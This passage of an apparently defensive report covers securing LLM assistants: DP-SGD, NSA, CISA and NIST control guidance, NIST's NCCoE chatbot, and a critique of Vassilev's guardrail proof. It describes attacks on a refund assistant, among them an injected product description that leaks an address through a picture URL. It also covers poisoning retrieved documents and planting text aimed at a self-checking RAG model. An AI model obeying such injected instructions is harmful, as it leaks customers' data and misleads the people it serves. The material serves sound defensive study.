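| 19.61 | About 330 million | Almost 100% | 0.05 |

To train a model this way, developers usually use a method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each example in a batch of *B* examples produces a gradient *g*ᵢ, a list of the small changes to the weights that would improve the model's prediction of that example. DP-SGD shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C* and adds noise before averaging:

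$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

The limit prevents one unusual letter from changing the model much, and the noise, whose size depends on *σ*, hides the change that remains. They also obscure anything the model can learn only from a few letters, such as how to answer questions about an uncommon treatment. Accuracy therefore tends to fall most for rare cases, and the size of the loss depends on the model, the data and the chosen *ε*.

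The mathematical guarantee assumes the worst case. According to Vassilev and colleagues, developers who set *ε* by theory alone lose accuracy, so many choose large values. The 2020 US Census used 19.61, which in theory allows one record to make a result hundreds of millions of times more likely. Actual protection may be much better but is hard to estimate. Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing it by attacking the trained model, for instance with canaries.

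The strength of the guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If the hospital sets *ε* = 0.1 for each letter and a patient has 20 letters in the data, the guarantee for all her letters together weakens to *ε* = 2. Differential privacy in training protects only the training data, not the leaflet store, the patient files that the assistant retrieves or the system prompt. It also does not stop anyone from copying the model's abilities.

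### What the joint guidance asks of operators

NSA's data security sheet is meant mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and the owners of national security systems and critical infrastructure to review it. The sheet sets out ten practices:

| Practice | How the hospital might apply it |
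|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | Log who supplied each leaflet and letter |
| Verify integrity in storage and transport | Check hashes whenever files move |
| Sign trusted revisions | Have the pharmacist who edits a leaflet sign the new version |
| Use trusted infrastructure | Fine-tune the model in an isolated computing environment |
| Classify data and control access | Keep patient files apart from public leaflets |
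| Encrypt data | Protect files in storage, in transit and during processing |
| Store data securely | Use storage certified to federal cryptographic standards |
| Use privacy-preserving techniques | Mask names, or train with differential privacy |
| Delete data securely | Wipe drives before reusing or discarding them |
| Keep assessing risks | Review the system after incidents and when new threats appear |

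Most of this is ordinary data security, which the hospital should already practise for its patient records. The advice about the base model is harder to follow. NSA says that an organisation without the resources to check web-crawled data should not use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists. Almost every LLM was trained on such data, so the hospital cannot follow that advice literally if it downloads a model. It can follow another recommendation and ask the developer for assurances about its sources and for formal certification that the training data contained no known compromised material. But a developer could honestly certify a model with an undiscovered backdoor, because the certification covers only known compromises.

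The sheet gives no separate advice on RAG stores or system prompts, though its signing and access practices apply to documents as well as training data. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have replaced it. The closest later guidance covers AI supply chains. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2025), published in October 2025, refers readers to the data security sheet for more on protecting training data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) expanded that guidance in March 2026 with agencies from seven countries, including one American agency, NSA.

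The expanded guidance covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data, according to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the page where New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published it. The guidance links its risks to NIST's attack taxonomy where they match, so a buyer can find technical detail there on a risk such as poisoning. It lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise, and recommends using the listed risks to set questions and requirements for suppliers. The hospital could ask its model's developer how it filtered web data, whether it checked downloads against published hashes and how it looked for backdoors.

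## Security controls for language-model assistants

Narrow permissions, signed files and logs all help against hidden instructions and poisoned documents. NIST already describes all three in Special Publication (SP) 800-53, its general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which many organisations use for ordinary systems such as payroll and email. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays*, expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software. An organisation still has to work out which controls matter most for an assistant and how to adapt them.

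### How the catalogue works

SP 800-53 groups its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for Access Control and SI for System and Information Integrity. AC-06, for example, is least privilege, the sixth control in the AC family. Some controls have optional enhancements, which are numbered in brackets. SC-07 protects a system's boundary, and SC-07(10) adds measures to stop data from leaving the system.

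Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, RA-05, on vulnerability scanning, does not specify how often to scan. In its annotated outline for predictive AI, NIST (2026) suggests scanning when the system goes into use, after any significant change to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation sets according to risk.

An organisation selects only the controls each system needs, starting by rating the harm that a security failure could do as low, moderate or high. "Moderate" means serious but not severe or catastrophic. An online shop might rate its assistant as moderate because it can look up thousands of customers' addresses. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, lists a baseline of controls for each rating, and SP 800-53A explains how to check them.

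### From a baseline to an overlay

An overlay adapts these controls to one technology, sector or mission. Any group may write one, and can add controls to a baseline, remove or reword them, set values the controls leave open and explain how to apply them. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) gives existing examples, including NIST's overlay for the computers that run industrial equipment and CISA's for high-value assets.

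The idea of overlays for AI came from people who were helping NIST with its Cyber AI Profile. Katerina Megas, who leads that work, said they had also asked for guidance on implementing specific controls, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper with five use cases. The January 2026 outline assigned them to a planned series of reports:

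| Use case | Planned report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, including LLM assistants | IR 8605B | Summarising internal documents |
| Predictive AI | IR 8605A | Forecasting when machinery will fail |
| Single agent | IR 8605D | An office assistant that creates calendar entries |
| Several agents working together | IR 8605D | Checking and paying expense claims |
| AI developers | IR 8605C | Protecting a model's weights |

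The first report in the series, IR 8605, will explain the method. The overlays are not complete security programmes. The concept paper assumed that an organisation already had basics such as access control and an incident response plan, and the January outline assumed that it had implemented the whole moderate baseline.

This assumption keeps the overlays short, because NIST can concentrate on what AI changes. It also makes them harder to use for organizations without the baseline. A federal agency may already have it in place, but a company with two programmers probably does not and would have to start there. Even the agency would have more to do, because six of the eleven example controls in the outline are outside the moderate baseline, including the one that stops data from leaving the system.

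NIST was also unsure about the assumption and asked workshop participants whether the moderate baseline captures the risks of AI systems, where it might miss new ones, and what the project could use instead. In the outline, NIST says it will revisit the question.

### What the January outline contains

Each sample entry in the outline states whether the control is in the moderate baseline, which stages of the AI life cycle it applies to, what it assumes, how to adapt it, and which attacks in NIST's taxonomy it addresses. For example, the entry for AC-06 applies least privilege to models, data pipelines and AI agents as well as people. It suggests giving each automated service a unique identity with access only to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. Investigators can then tell which service read a file it should not have.

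In the outline's two scenarios, one model predicts equipment failures from sensor readings and another screens job applicants' CVs. Either model may run on the organisation's own computers or on a supplier's.

The discussion draft is rough in places. It links a denial-of-service control to NISTAML.031, which the taxonomy lists under privacy. Another entry, SI-03(08), recommends checking incoming data for system commands, much as software checks for SQL injection. That is sensible for sensor readings, which should contain only numbers. For an assistant, it would conflict with the NCSC's warning about the SQL comparison, and NIST would need to rewrite the entry before using it in an overlay for assistants.

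### What NIST proposes for assistants

Pillitteri and Vassilev describe an assistant use case in which employees use generative AI inside an organisation, for example to write summaries or analyse data. The model may run on the organisation's computers or a supplier's, and the assistant may retrieve text from the organisation's private documents, the web, or both.

An organisation that hosts the model itself can restrict access to the weights and check whether anyone has altered them. If a supplier hosts the model, the organisation can only ask for evidence that the supplier does this. An assistant that reads only the web is exposed to strangers' instructions but may have little private data to leak. One that also reads private files has two of the three elements of Willison's "lethal trifecta"; the third is a way to send data out.

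Pillitteri and Vassilev list 13 risks for this use case, matching the 13 attacks on generative AI in the index of the 2025 taxonomy. For one of these, model poisoning, they suggest eleven controls as a starting point, including least privilege, control over configuration changes, software integrity checks, and controls on suppliers. These measures would make it hard for an intruder to replace the organisation's model with a tampered copy, but they would do less about a backdoor that was in the model from the start.

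In the method's last step, the organisation compares the suggested controls with those it already has. It has to do this for each component, since a company may have excellent access control on its email server and none on the document store its assistant searches.

The slides contain no such list for prompt injection, direct or indirect, though these are the attacks most specific to assistants. They also don't cover assistants that serve the public. A shop's customer-service assistant answers strangers and issues refunds, so it is closer to the single-agent use case, but the examples for that use case also serve employees. Abaya, who works for the IT company Pellera, describes them as an office copilot that can act on a user's emails and files, and a coding assistant. The outline lets organisations combine overlays, so the shop could use both and add its own controls for hostile customers.

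NIST appears not to have published a draft of the assistant overlay as of early December 2026. In January, it planned to publish drafts of the method report and the predictive overlay by the end of June 2026, the other volumes during 2026 and 2027, and final versions of all of them in 2027 if resources allowed. Since the assistant overlay is third in the planned order, it may not appear soon. It may also need new attack identifiers, because the project page still refers to the 2025 taxonomy, which NIST is replacing.

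### Outcomes in the Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), also known as the Cyber AI Profile or IR 8596, is for people who have to decide what to do first. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, grouped into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

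For each outcome, the profile adds AI considerations in three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's AI systems, including the shop's assistant. "Defend" covers using AI for security work, such as sorting through alerts. "Thwart" covers attacks that others carry out with AI, such as a fake video call from the shop's owner to its accountant.

The profile also proposes a priority for each outcome in each area, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). Megas and colleagues call the ranking subjective and stress that 3 does not mean unimportant. Some of the choices are debatable. Under Secure, protecting stored data has priority 1, while plans for responding to incidents have priority 3. An organisation whose agent can spend money might reasonably want such a plan before deploying the agent. The profile's advice on these plans is still unusually concrete. It suggests reducing the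 model's access to data, tools or networks, using logs to find the problem, and restoring an earlier version of the model or even of its dataset.

Least privilege shows how the profile differs from an overlay. Outcome PR.AA-05 calls for organisations to define, enforce and review access permissions, and to follow the principle of least privilege. The profile gives this outcome priority 1 under Secure, advises organisations to grant AI agents only the permissions their role needs, and refers the reader to 12 controls in SP 800-53, including AC-06. A manager could use this to make the assistant's permissions a high priority for the year. The engineer who sets those permissions needs the detail of AC-06, which an overlay would adapt to an assistant.

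At the January workshop, NIST reported requests for more guidance on sandboxing, systems with several agents, and the extra risk from tools. It held three online working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026, and has since renamed the document the Cyber SI Profile. NIST had planned to release the next draft in 2026, but in mid-November its *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

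### Advice for developers and operators

Some controls have to be in place before customers see the assistant. SP 800-218A extends NIST's secure software development framework to generative AI. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, it identifies the security-critical parts of a model and sets out good practices for protecting them. Abaya's examples of such parts are training data, evaluation data, weights, system prompts and deployment settings. The planned overlay for developers would map these practices to controls in SP 800-53, so that a company could manage them alongside its existing controls. It would also draw on NIST's draft guidelines on misuse, AI 800-1, whose second version came out in January 2025.

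A retailer that pays for access to another company's model never sees the training data or weights, but it does write the system prompt. It can keep the prompt under version control, require a second person to approve changes, and retest the assistant after each change, because a sentence added to make the assistant friendlier might also make it approve more refunds.

The April 2024 information sheet *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from NSA, CISA and partner agencies, is for organisations that run a model someone else developed, on their own premises or in a private cloud. It advises them to verify the model's origin and integrity with signatures and checksums, and to inspect it in an isolated environment before moving it to the main network. Once the model is in use, the sheet recommends protecting its weights, validating API inputs, logging the model's inputs and outputs, and hiring outside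 experts to test it. If an organisation only calls a model over the internet, much of this falls to the supplier, but the organisation can still keep its own logs and arrange its own tests.

The joint guidance of May 2026 on agents also warns against relying on old permission decisions, and says the software should check each request when the agent makes it. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA followed with ten practices for incidents in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for companies that train or evaluate very capable agents, though the agencies say they may also suit companies that deploy them. One practice that would work well for a shop is to verify and strengthen the limits on a stopped agent before letting it resume, which would be just as useful after an attack.

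### Three attacks on a refund assistant

Suppose the shop's assistant can look up orders, read product pages and the returns policy, and issue refunds of up to $100. Three people try to abuse it:

- A customer claims that a manager has approved a refund on an order that belongs to someone else.
- An outside seller, who writes the descriptions of his own products on the site, hides an instruction in one of them. It directs the assistant to put the customer's home address into the web address of a picture.
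- A thief with a stolen staff password rewrites the returns policy so that customers may keep any item under $100 and still get their money back.

In NIST's taxonomy, the first attack is a direct prompting attack and the second is an indirect prompt injection. The third is closest to an indirect prompt injection, since it tampers with a document that the model reads. The mapping below is an illustration. All of the controls appear in NIST's outline for predictive AI, but NIST has not matched them to these attacks.

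| Attack | Controls | How the shop could apply them |
|---|---|---|
| False claim of approval | AC-03, Access Enforcement | The refund tool checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer and that the sum is within the limit |
| | AC-06, Least Privilege | The tool can pay only the card used for the order |
| | SI-10, Information Input Validation | The tool rejects order numbers and sums in the wrong format |
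| Instruction in a product description | AC-06, Least Privilege | The assistant can retrieve only the current customer's details |
| | SI-15, Information Output Filtering | Software removes pictures and links to sites that the shop has not approved |
| | SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration | The shop's servers refuse to send data to unknown addresses |
| Rewritten returns policy | CM-03, Configuration Change Control | A second employee must approve each change |
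| | CM-05, Access Restrictions for Change | Only two employees can edit the policy |
| | SI-07, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | Software compares the policy with the last approved copy |
| All three | AU-02, Event Logging | The shop records the login, the retrieved passages and every tool request |
| | AU-06, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | An employee looks through unusual refunds |

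The controls on the first attack are the most dependable because they check only the request that the model sends to the refund tool, which contains an order number and a sum. Even if a customer gets the model to treat him as the shop's owner, the tool will still block a refund on a stranger's order. Input validation is strong here for the same reason, but it would be far weaker on the customer's message, because honest and dishonest complaints can have the same format.

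If the shop applied SC-07(10) only to its own servers, the second attack could still leak the address, because the customer's browser fetches the picture, as in EchoLeak, and the request never passes through the shop's network. The output filter therefore has to remove the picture before the reply reaches the browser, and it must not have the gaps that EchoLeak exploited in Microsoft's filter.

The approval rule matters most against the third attack, as it did for the hospital's leaflets. Logs of the retrieved passages would help afterwards, because the shop could use them to find every customer who received the wrong terms.

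### What the controls leave open

Every control in the table can work as intended and the shop can still lose money to a false refund claim. Suppose a customer falsely tells the assistant that a $40 lamp arrived broken. The order is his, the amount is within the limit, the refund goes to his own card, and the log shows nothing unusual. If the assistant issues the refund, the shop loses $40. The refund tool can check whether the assistant is allowed to issue it, but the model has to judge whether the customer's story justifies it.

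People can tell human staff the same lie, but wording that persuades a model once will often persuade it again, so one person can use it on many accounts or sell it to others. The shop can estimate the damage by multiplying the limit per refund by the number of refunds the software allows in a day and the number of days before someone reads the logs. With a limit of $100, 60 refunds a day and nobody reading the logs over a weekend, it could lose $12,000. A cap of $1,000 a day on all automatic refunds would reduce that to $2,000, but an attacker could use up the cap each morning and leave honest customers waiting for a member of staff.

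An injected instruction might also make the assistant give a customer false information, such as the wrong deadline for returns or a fraudster's phone number. An output filter can compare phone numbers with the shop's own list, but it cannot reliably detect a wrong deadline. The shop can avoid this problem by having ordinary software, rather than the model, supply the sentence about the deadline.

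An audit may miss these gaps. An assessor using SP 800-53A can confirm that the shop has an output filter and that it works on a set of examples, but the next attacker may use something outside that set. The catalogue also addresses this problem with controls for penetration testing (CA-08) and continuous monitoring (CA-07), and NIST (2026) has argued from a mathematical proof that AI systems need constant monitoring and updating. A simpler option for the shop is to hold the refund until the lamp is back in the warehouse. This makes the lie much harder to profit from, but it also makes every honest customer wait.

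## How NIST secured its own chatbot

NIST's cybersecurity centre, NCCoE, built and had to secure a chatbot that helps staff search NIST's security publications. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues, 2025; NIST IR 8579) describes the system as it stood in April 2025. Two of the eleven authors worked for NIST and the other nine for MITRE. The report records what one team chose to do and why, and is, in its own words, "not intended to serve as implementation guidance".

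NIST published the draft in June 2025 and re-issued it on 31 July. According to NIST's *Development of an Internal-Use NCCoE Chatbot* (2025), the revision was meant to show more clearly what a chatbot with RAG can do that a general LLM cannot. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a second draft or a final version, and NCCoE's list of AI projects gives the chatbot's status as "Reviewing Comments". In January, NCCoE (2026) still described the chatbot as an internal pilot and planned further publications on threats to LLM and RAG systems and on writing prompts. Searching for the report by number works best, because NIST also lists it as *Development and Implementation of the NCCoE Chatbot*.

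### Why NCCoE wanted a chatbot

NCCoE has more than 250 publications, and many contain detailed technical instructions. An ordinary search engine can find the right document, but the reader often still has to look for the right page. A commercial chatbot might summarise the page, but its supplier may store what staff type, and NCCoE was also worried about the cost. NCCoE therefore decided to run an open model on its own hardware and connect it to NIST's publications.

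Booth and colleagues illustrate the benefit by asking three chatbots how to run the "active scans" described in a guide to securing equipment that monitors patients at home. NCCoE's chatbot listed the menu items to click and cited page 39. Meta AI and ChatGPT gave general advice about scanning a network, such as choosing suitable tools and analysing the results. NCCoE's chatbot and Meta AI both used Llama models, so the difference between their answers probably came from the retrieved page, but this is only one example.

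### From a question to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, NCCoE's software splits each PDF into pages and stores the text of each page with its file name, web address and page number, so the chatbot can cite specific pages. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. A database stores the vectors.

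When an employee asks about active scans, the same embedding model converts the question into a vector, and the database returns the three passages with the closest vectors. Booth and colleagues attribute most failures in such systems to this retrieval step. If none of the three passages contains the menu instructions, a model restricted to them cannot answer correctly.

The main model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reads the passages one at a time. It answers from the first, then revises its answer after reading each of the others. If *q* is the question, *c*₁ to *c*₃ are the passages and *M* is the model, the three answers are

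$$a_1=M(q,c_1),\qquad a_2=M(q,c_2,a_1),\qquad a_3=M(q,c_3,a_2)$$

The model can also reply that it found no answer in NCCoE's documents. But it sometimes invents an answer, even when the retrieved passages contain the right one. The software therefore runs the model again to check whether the passages support the answer. If the model responds that they do not, the software doesn't show the answer to the employee.

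The team tried a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, but it responded too slowly on the four graphics processors in their workstation. Each question already takes at least four runs of the model, three to write the answer and one to check it.

### The threats and the safeguards

Booth and colleagues discuss threats throughout the report. The table matches them with the safeguards that NCCoE used.

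| Threat | Safeguard | What the safeguard leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure of what staff type | The model runs inside NCCoE's network | An intruder on that network |
| A tampered model | NCCoE downloads models directly from their producers | A flaw that was already in the producer's version |
| Unauthorised access | Only trusted users on a virtual private network (VPN) can reach the chatbot | A dishonest employee or a stolen account |
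| Prompt injection | Filters on inputs and outputs | Attacks that also get past the filter |
| Invented answers | The final check, and citations to pages | Errors that the model makes twice |
| Poisoned documents | The chatbot searches only NIST publications | A false page in NIST's own collection |

The report presents the last measure, restricting the chatbot to NIST publications, as a way to get relevant answers, so its role as a safeguard is an inference from the design.

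The description of the prompt injection filter is hard to follow. Booth and colleagues promise "robust input validation" in the introduction, but in the threat analysis they explain only that NCCoE filters inputs and outputs in the same way as it deals with invented answers. That makes sense for an output, which the model can compare with the retrieved passages, but less sense for an input, because a question contains no claim for a passage to support. The final check is therefore the only filter they explain in any detail. They list stronger guardrails and rigorous validation against prompt injection as future work, and cite the paper that introduced CaMeL. They also call continuous monitoring crucial, but they were still planning secure logging and a system to monitor the logs.

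The NCCoE chatbot's best protection may be how little it can do. It has no tools for sending email or changing files, it searches only documents that NIST has already published, and it reads no messages or web pages from strangers, so it has almost none of Willison's "lethal trifecta". A successful attack could make it give an employee false security advice, which might do real harm if followed, but could not make it issue a refund or open a patient's file.

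### What the evaluation measured

The team prepared about 100 questions with correct answers. To save time, they had an LLM write a larger set, then selected and revised the best by hand. Most of the LLM's questions were too vague to use. The chatbot answered the final set, and Ragas, an evaluation tool that uses an LLM as the judge, compared its answers with the correct ones.

People graded only a very small subset. Their scores and those from Ragas had a Pearson correlation of 0.7872. For human scores *x*ᵢ and automated scores *y*ᵢ, with averages *x̄* and *ȳ*, the correlation is

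$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

A correlation coefficient equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The 0.7872 describes the grader, not the chatbot. The report does not give the share of questions the chatbot answered correctly.

The figure is also weak evidence about the grader. Booth and colleagues do not give the size of the subset, and say they would need many more human grades to draw a statistically confident conclusion. If people had graded ten answers, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.31 to 0.95. Correlation also cannot detect some errors. If Ragas added 0.2 to every score, *r* would stay the same. The team found that Ragas often gave 0.2 to an empty response. They concluded that automated grading can help during development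 but cannot yet replace rigorous human assessment.

Other research on NIST's site is more favourable to automated grading. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human and LLM judgements of whether documents were relevant to a search. People were stricter, but the study supports using LLM judges in academic evaluations modelled on NIST's Text Retrieval Conference. A judge that is lenient to every system can still rank them correctly, but it is much less help in deciding whether one system's answers are good enough, which is what NCCoE needed to know.

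The questions tested whether the chatbot could find and summarise guidance, not whether it could resist attack, and the report contains no attack success rate for prompt injection, jailbreaks or poisoned documents. The team plans further tests, including adding typing errors to questions and measuring how far a question strays from the topics in the collection. These would show how the chatbot handles careless users' questions, but they do not replace red teaming by someone who knows how the final check works.

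### A false page with an accurate citation

Suppose an intruder gets into the store of PDFs and changes a recommended password length from 15 characters to 5. When an employee asks how long passwords should be, the database retrieves the altered page, the model answers "5", and the final check passes the answer because it matches the page. The citation is also accurate, but if it leads to the altered copy, the employee will find the same wrong number.

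The check works as intended in this case because it tests faithfulness to the source rather than truth. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) defines faithfulness strictly by the retrieved text and argues that this suits organisations whose documents are the authoritative record. NIST's publications are such a record, so testing for faithfulness is reasonable as long as nobody has tampered with them.

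*Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check as part of a detector for poisoned documents, using Llama 3.3 70B, the model NCCoE planned to switch to. One component of the detector estimated whether the retrieved documents supported the answer. Used alone, it caught none of the poisoned cases in a mixed set of about 15. That component was a small specialised model, so the result does not give the failure rate of NCCoE's check, but an answer copied from a false document will agree with that document whichever model compares them.

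The complete detector, which also looked for suspicious wording and for contradictions within and between documents, did better against some attacks than others:

| Change to the document | Share of poisoned cases detected |
|---|---|
| Added instruction to the model | 100% |
| Added contradictory statement | 53.3% |
| False qualifications or hedging | 20% |
| Replaced name or number | 0% |

These percentages are imprecise because each type of attack had only 15 poisoned cases. The order still makes sense, since a changed number doesn't look out of place in a reference document the way an added command does. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) makes a related criticism, that researchers had tested earlier defences almost entirely on poisoned text with statistical oddities. For the altered password rule, NCCoE would do better to compare the file's hash with that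 of the published version, which works even when the text looks normal.

The order in which the model reads the passages may also matter. If the altered page comes first, the model carries the number it contains into the next step as part of its own earlier answer. If the page comes last, no later passage can correct it before the final check. Booth and colleagues do not report testing either case.

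### One model as author and checker

Using the same model for the final check saves memory and avoids maintaining a second one. The check can catch some invented answers, since comparing a finished answer with a passage is a narrower task than writing the answer. But if the model misinterprets a technical term when writing the answer, it may repeat the error in the check.

A checker that shares the model's mistakes can let more bad answers through. In a hypothetical example, misleading text fools the model in 10 out of 100 attempts. A checker that misses one bad answer in ten, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, would let one of those 10 through. If the same model checks its own answers, it might accept eight of them.

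An attacker can also target the check itself. When the model checks its answer, it rereads the passages it used to write it, including any planted text, so one document could contain instructions for both steps. Giri and colleagues, discussing another system called Self-RAG, note that it is unclear whether self-correction can withstand input designed to manipulate it. The same doubt applies to NCCoE's system.

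MITRE (2024) compares safeguards for public chatbots to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but several together let fewer risks through. A different model for NCCoE's final check would probably have had different weaknesses. That model could have been small, since the support-checking model that Giri and colleagues used ran on an ordinary processor.

### Opening the chatbot to the public

Booth and colleagues expect better search to help the wider community as well as NCCoE's researchers, and they list testing before public release as future work. A public release would mean removing the VPN restriction. NCCoE could ask the public to create accounts and limit how many questions each account may send, but it could no longer assume that users were trustworthy.

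Hosting the chatbot locally would still keep questions away from an outside supplier, but it would not keep the chatbot running if thousands of people, or one attacker with a program, sent questions to a single workstation. The team already wanted software that could serve several users at once. Downloading the model from its producer and restricting the collection to NIST publications would remain worthwhile, provided that NCCoE also controlled who could change the stored copies.

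The chatbot's answers would also still include citations if it had a larger audience, but the citations would protect people less. Booth and colleagues consider the risk from invented answers minimal for internal users because they assume that NIST researchers will notice errors. They acknowledge that a larger audience might be misled. A small business owner who asks how to secure his network may not know enough to doubt the answer, and may not open a PDF of several hundred pages to check it.

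The final check might help against some jailbreaks, because NIST's publications would not support most phishing emails or insults. However, the report names the main model, the embedding model, the database and the number of passages retrieved, and the documents are public. An attacker with suitable hardware could build a close copy and attack it repeatedly before sending any questions to NCCoE. NCCoE would therefore need to test the public version with adaptive attacks.

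Two of the planned improvements would create new risks. The prototype answers each question separately, so attackers cannot jailbreak it by gradual escalation, but they could try this once the team adds the ability to hold a conversation. The team also wanted to store common questions and answers so that the chatbot could answer repeated questions faster. If the software stored answers without human review, an attacker who obtained one false answer to a popular question could have the chatbot repeat it to everyone who asked later.

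## NIST's proof about the limits of fixed guardrails

NCCoE planned stronger guardrails for its chatbot. Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who co-wrote the attack taxonomy, argues that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. He published a supporting mathematical proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), a seven-page article in the May–June issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. The preprint, Vassilev (2025), gives the steps in full. In June, NIST announced the result as a reason to abandon "one and done" security and keep monitoring and updating AI systems. The central theorem is correct apart from an easily repaired gap, but it concerns the length of computer programs. The argument extending it to hostile prompts is much weaker than NIST's announcement suggests.

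### Policies, checkers and forbidden prompts

Vassilev begins with a policy, Π, an organisation's set of rules about what its AI system must refuse. A bank's policy might forbid requests for phishing emails. He writes Ω for the set of all possible prompts and Γ for the set of forbidden ones. At first he assumes an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power.

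A checker, *C*, receives a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*. It returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a valid proof of it. Vassilev uses the word "checker" for guardrails of every kind, including filters on training data, prompt classifiers, approval steps and network protections, but most guardrails don't check proofs. The bank's input filter, for example, receives a message and either blocks it or lets it through.

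He then shows that Γ is infinite. If the bank had only finitely many forbidden prompts, one would be the longest. A customer could put a harmless sentence about the weather in front of it. The result would still be a forbidden request for a phishing email, but longer than the longest forbidden prompt, which is a contradiction.

The members of an infinite set can still be easy to recognise. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, but the last digit identifies any of them. So an infinite number of forbidden prompts does not by itself make filtering impossible, but Vassilev needs this infinity for his main theorem.

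### A search that can never succeed

According to Theorem 2, for every checker there is a true statement *T* for which no proof will make the checker return 1. Vassilev uses the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits," where *x* is a forbidden prompt and *n* is a whole number.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A prompt that repeats the letter "a" a million times has very low complexity, because the program only needs the letter and the number of repetitions. A string of a million random characters usually has high complexity, because the program has to contain nearly all of them.

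Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so *T* must be true for infinitely many of them. Vassilev then describes a program that searches for such a prompt. It goes through forbidden prompts and possible proofs in order of length, and runs the checker on each combination. As soon as the checker accepts a proof of *T* for some prompt *x*, the program outputs *x* and stops.

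The number *n* appears only once in this search program, and writing it down takes about log₂ *n* bits. The rest of the program, which includes the checker, has a fixed length of *c* bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is therefore shorter than *n* bits:

$$c+\log_2 n<n$$

If *c* is 10,000 and *n* is 20,000, for example, the search program has about 10,015 bits. Suppose it stops and outputs a prompt. The checker must then have accepted a proof that every program that outputs this prompt is longer than 20,000 bits, but the search program is shorter than that and has just output it. The checker accepts only true statements, so the search must run forever. Because the search tries every prompt and every proof, it would eventually stop if a valid proof existed. The checker therefore cannot confirm *T* for any forbidden prompt, although *T* is true for infinitely many of them.

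Vassilev adapted this argument from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every mathematical truth. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe Chaitin's version as a limit on what a formal system can prove about the Kolmogorov complexity of strings. Vassilev dropped the preprint's phrase about extending Gödel's theorem from the journal abstract, but NIST's announcement still presents the proof as an extension of the theorem.

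Theorems 4 and 5 apply the same reasoning to all prompts, whether forbidden or not. Vassilev concludes that there are truths no AI system will ever prove, though he adds that AI may still prove many that people have not.

### From program length to evasion

Vassilev concludes from Theorem 2 that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. In NIST's announcement, he makes the broader claim that some prompt can always potentially defeat "any defensive infrastructure that you have built around your AI system." As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a rebuttal of the proof, so the objections below are this report's own analysis.

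The main difficulty is that the checker fails to prove a statement about the prompt's Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't mean it fails to block the prompt. When Vassilev introduces the checker, his example is the statement that the policy forbids a given prompt. His conclusion would be much closer if he had shown that a checker could not confirm some statements of that kind, but the proof uses the statement about Kolmogorov complexity instead.

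A filter can enforce a policy perfectly even if it cannot prove how complex the forbidden messages are. Suppose a bank forbids every message that contains the word "lottery", and its filter searches for that word. There are infinitely many such messages, so Theorem 2 applies, and beyond some length the filter cannot prove how complex any of them are. It still blocks all of them and lets every other message through. The theorem also applies to harmless prompts, because there are infinitely many of those too, so no checker can prove that they are highly complex either. A checker's inability to prove complexity therefore does not show whether it can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

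The search program also has a gap. Vassilev has it go through the forbidden prompts of each length, so it needs a way to recognise them. Software that could do this would already be a perfect filter, though perhaps a very slow one. Searching through all strings instead fixes the gap and gives Chaitin's original theorem, but then the bank's policy plays no part in the search.

The claim about evasion also needs a condition that the system stay useful. A filter that blocks every message is useless, but it is a finite rule that stops every attack, and Theorem 2 has no condition that excludes it. Some useful guardrails are also immune to clever wording. For example, no prompt can make the online shop's refund tool exceed its $100 limit. Vassilev defines guardrails broadly enough to include such limits, so his conclusion is too strong in these cases.

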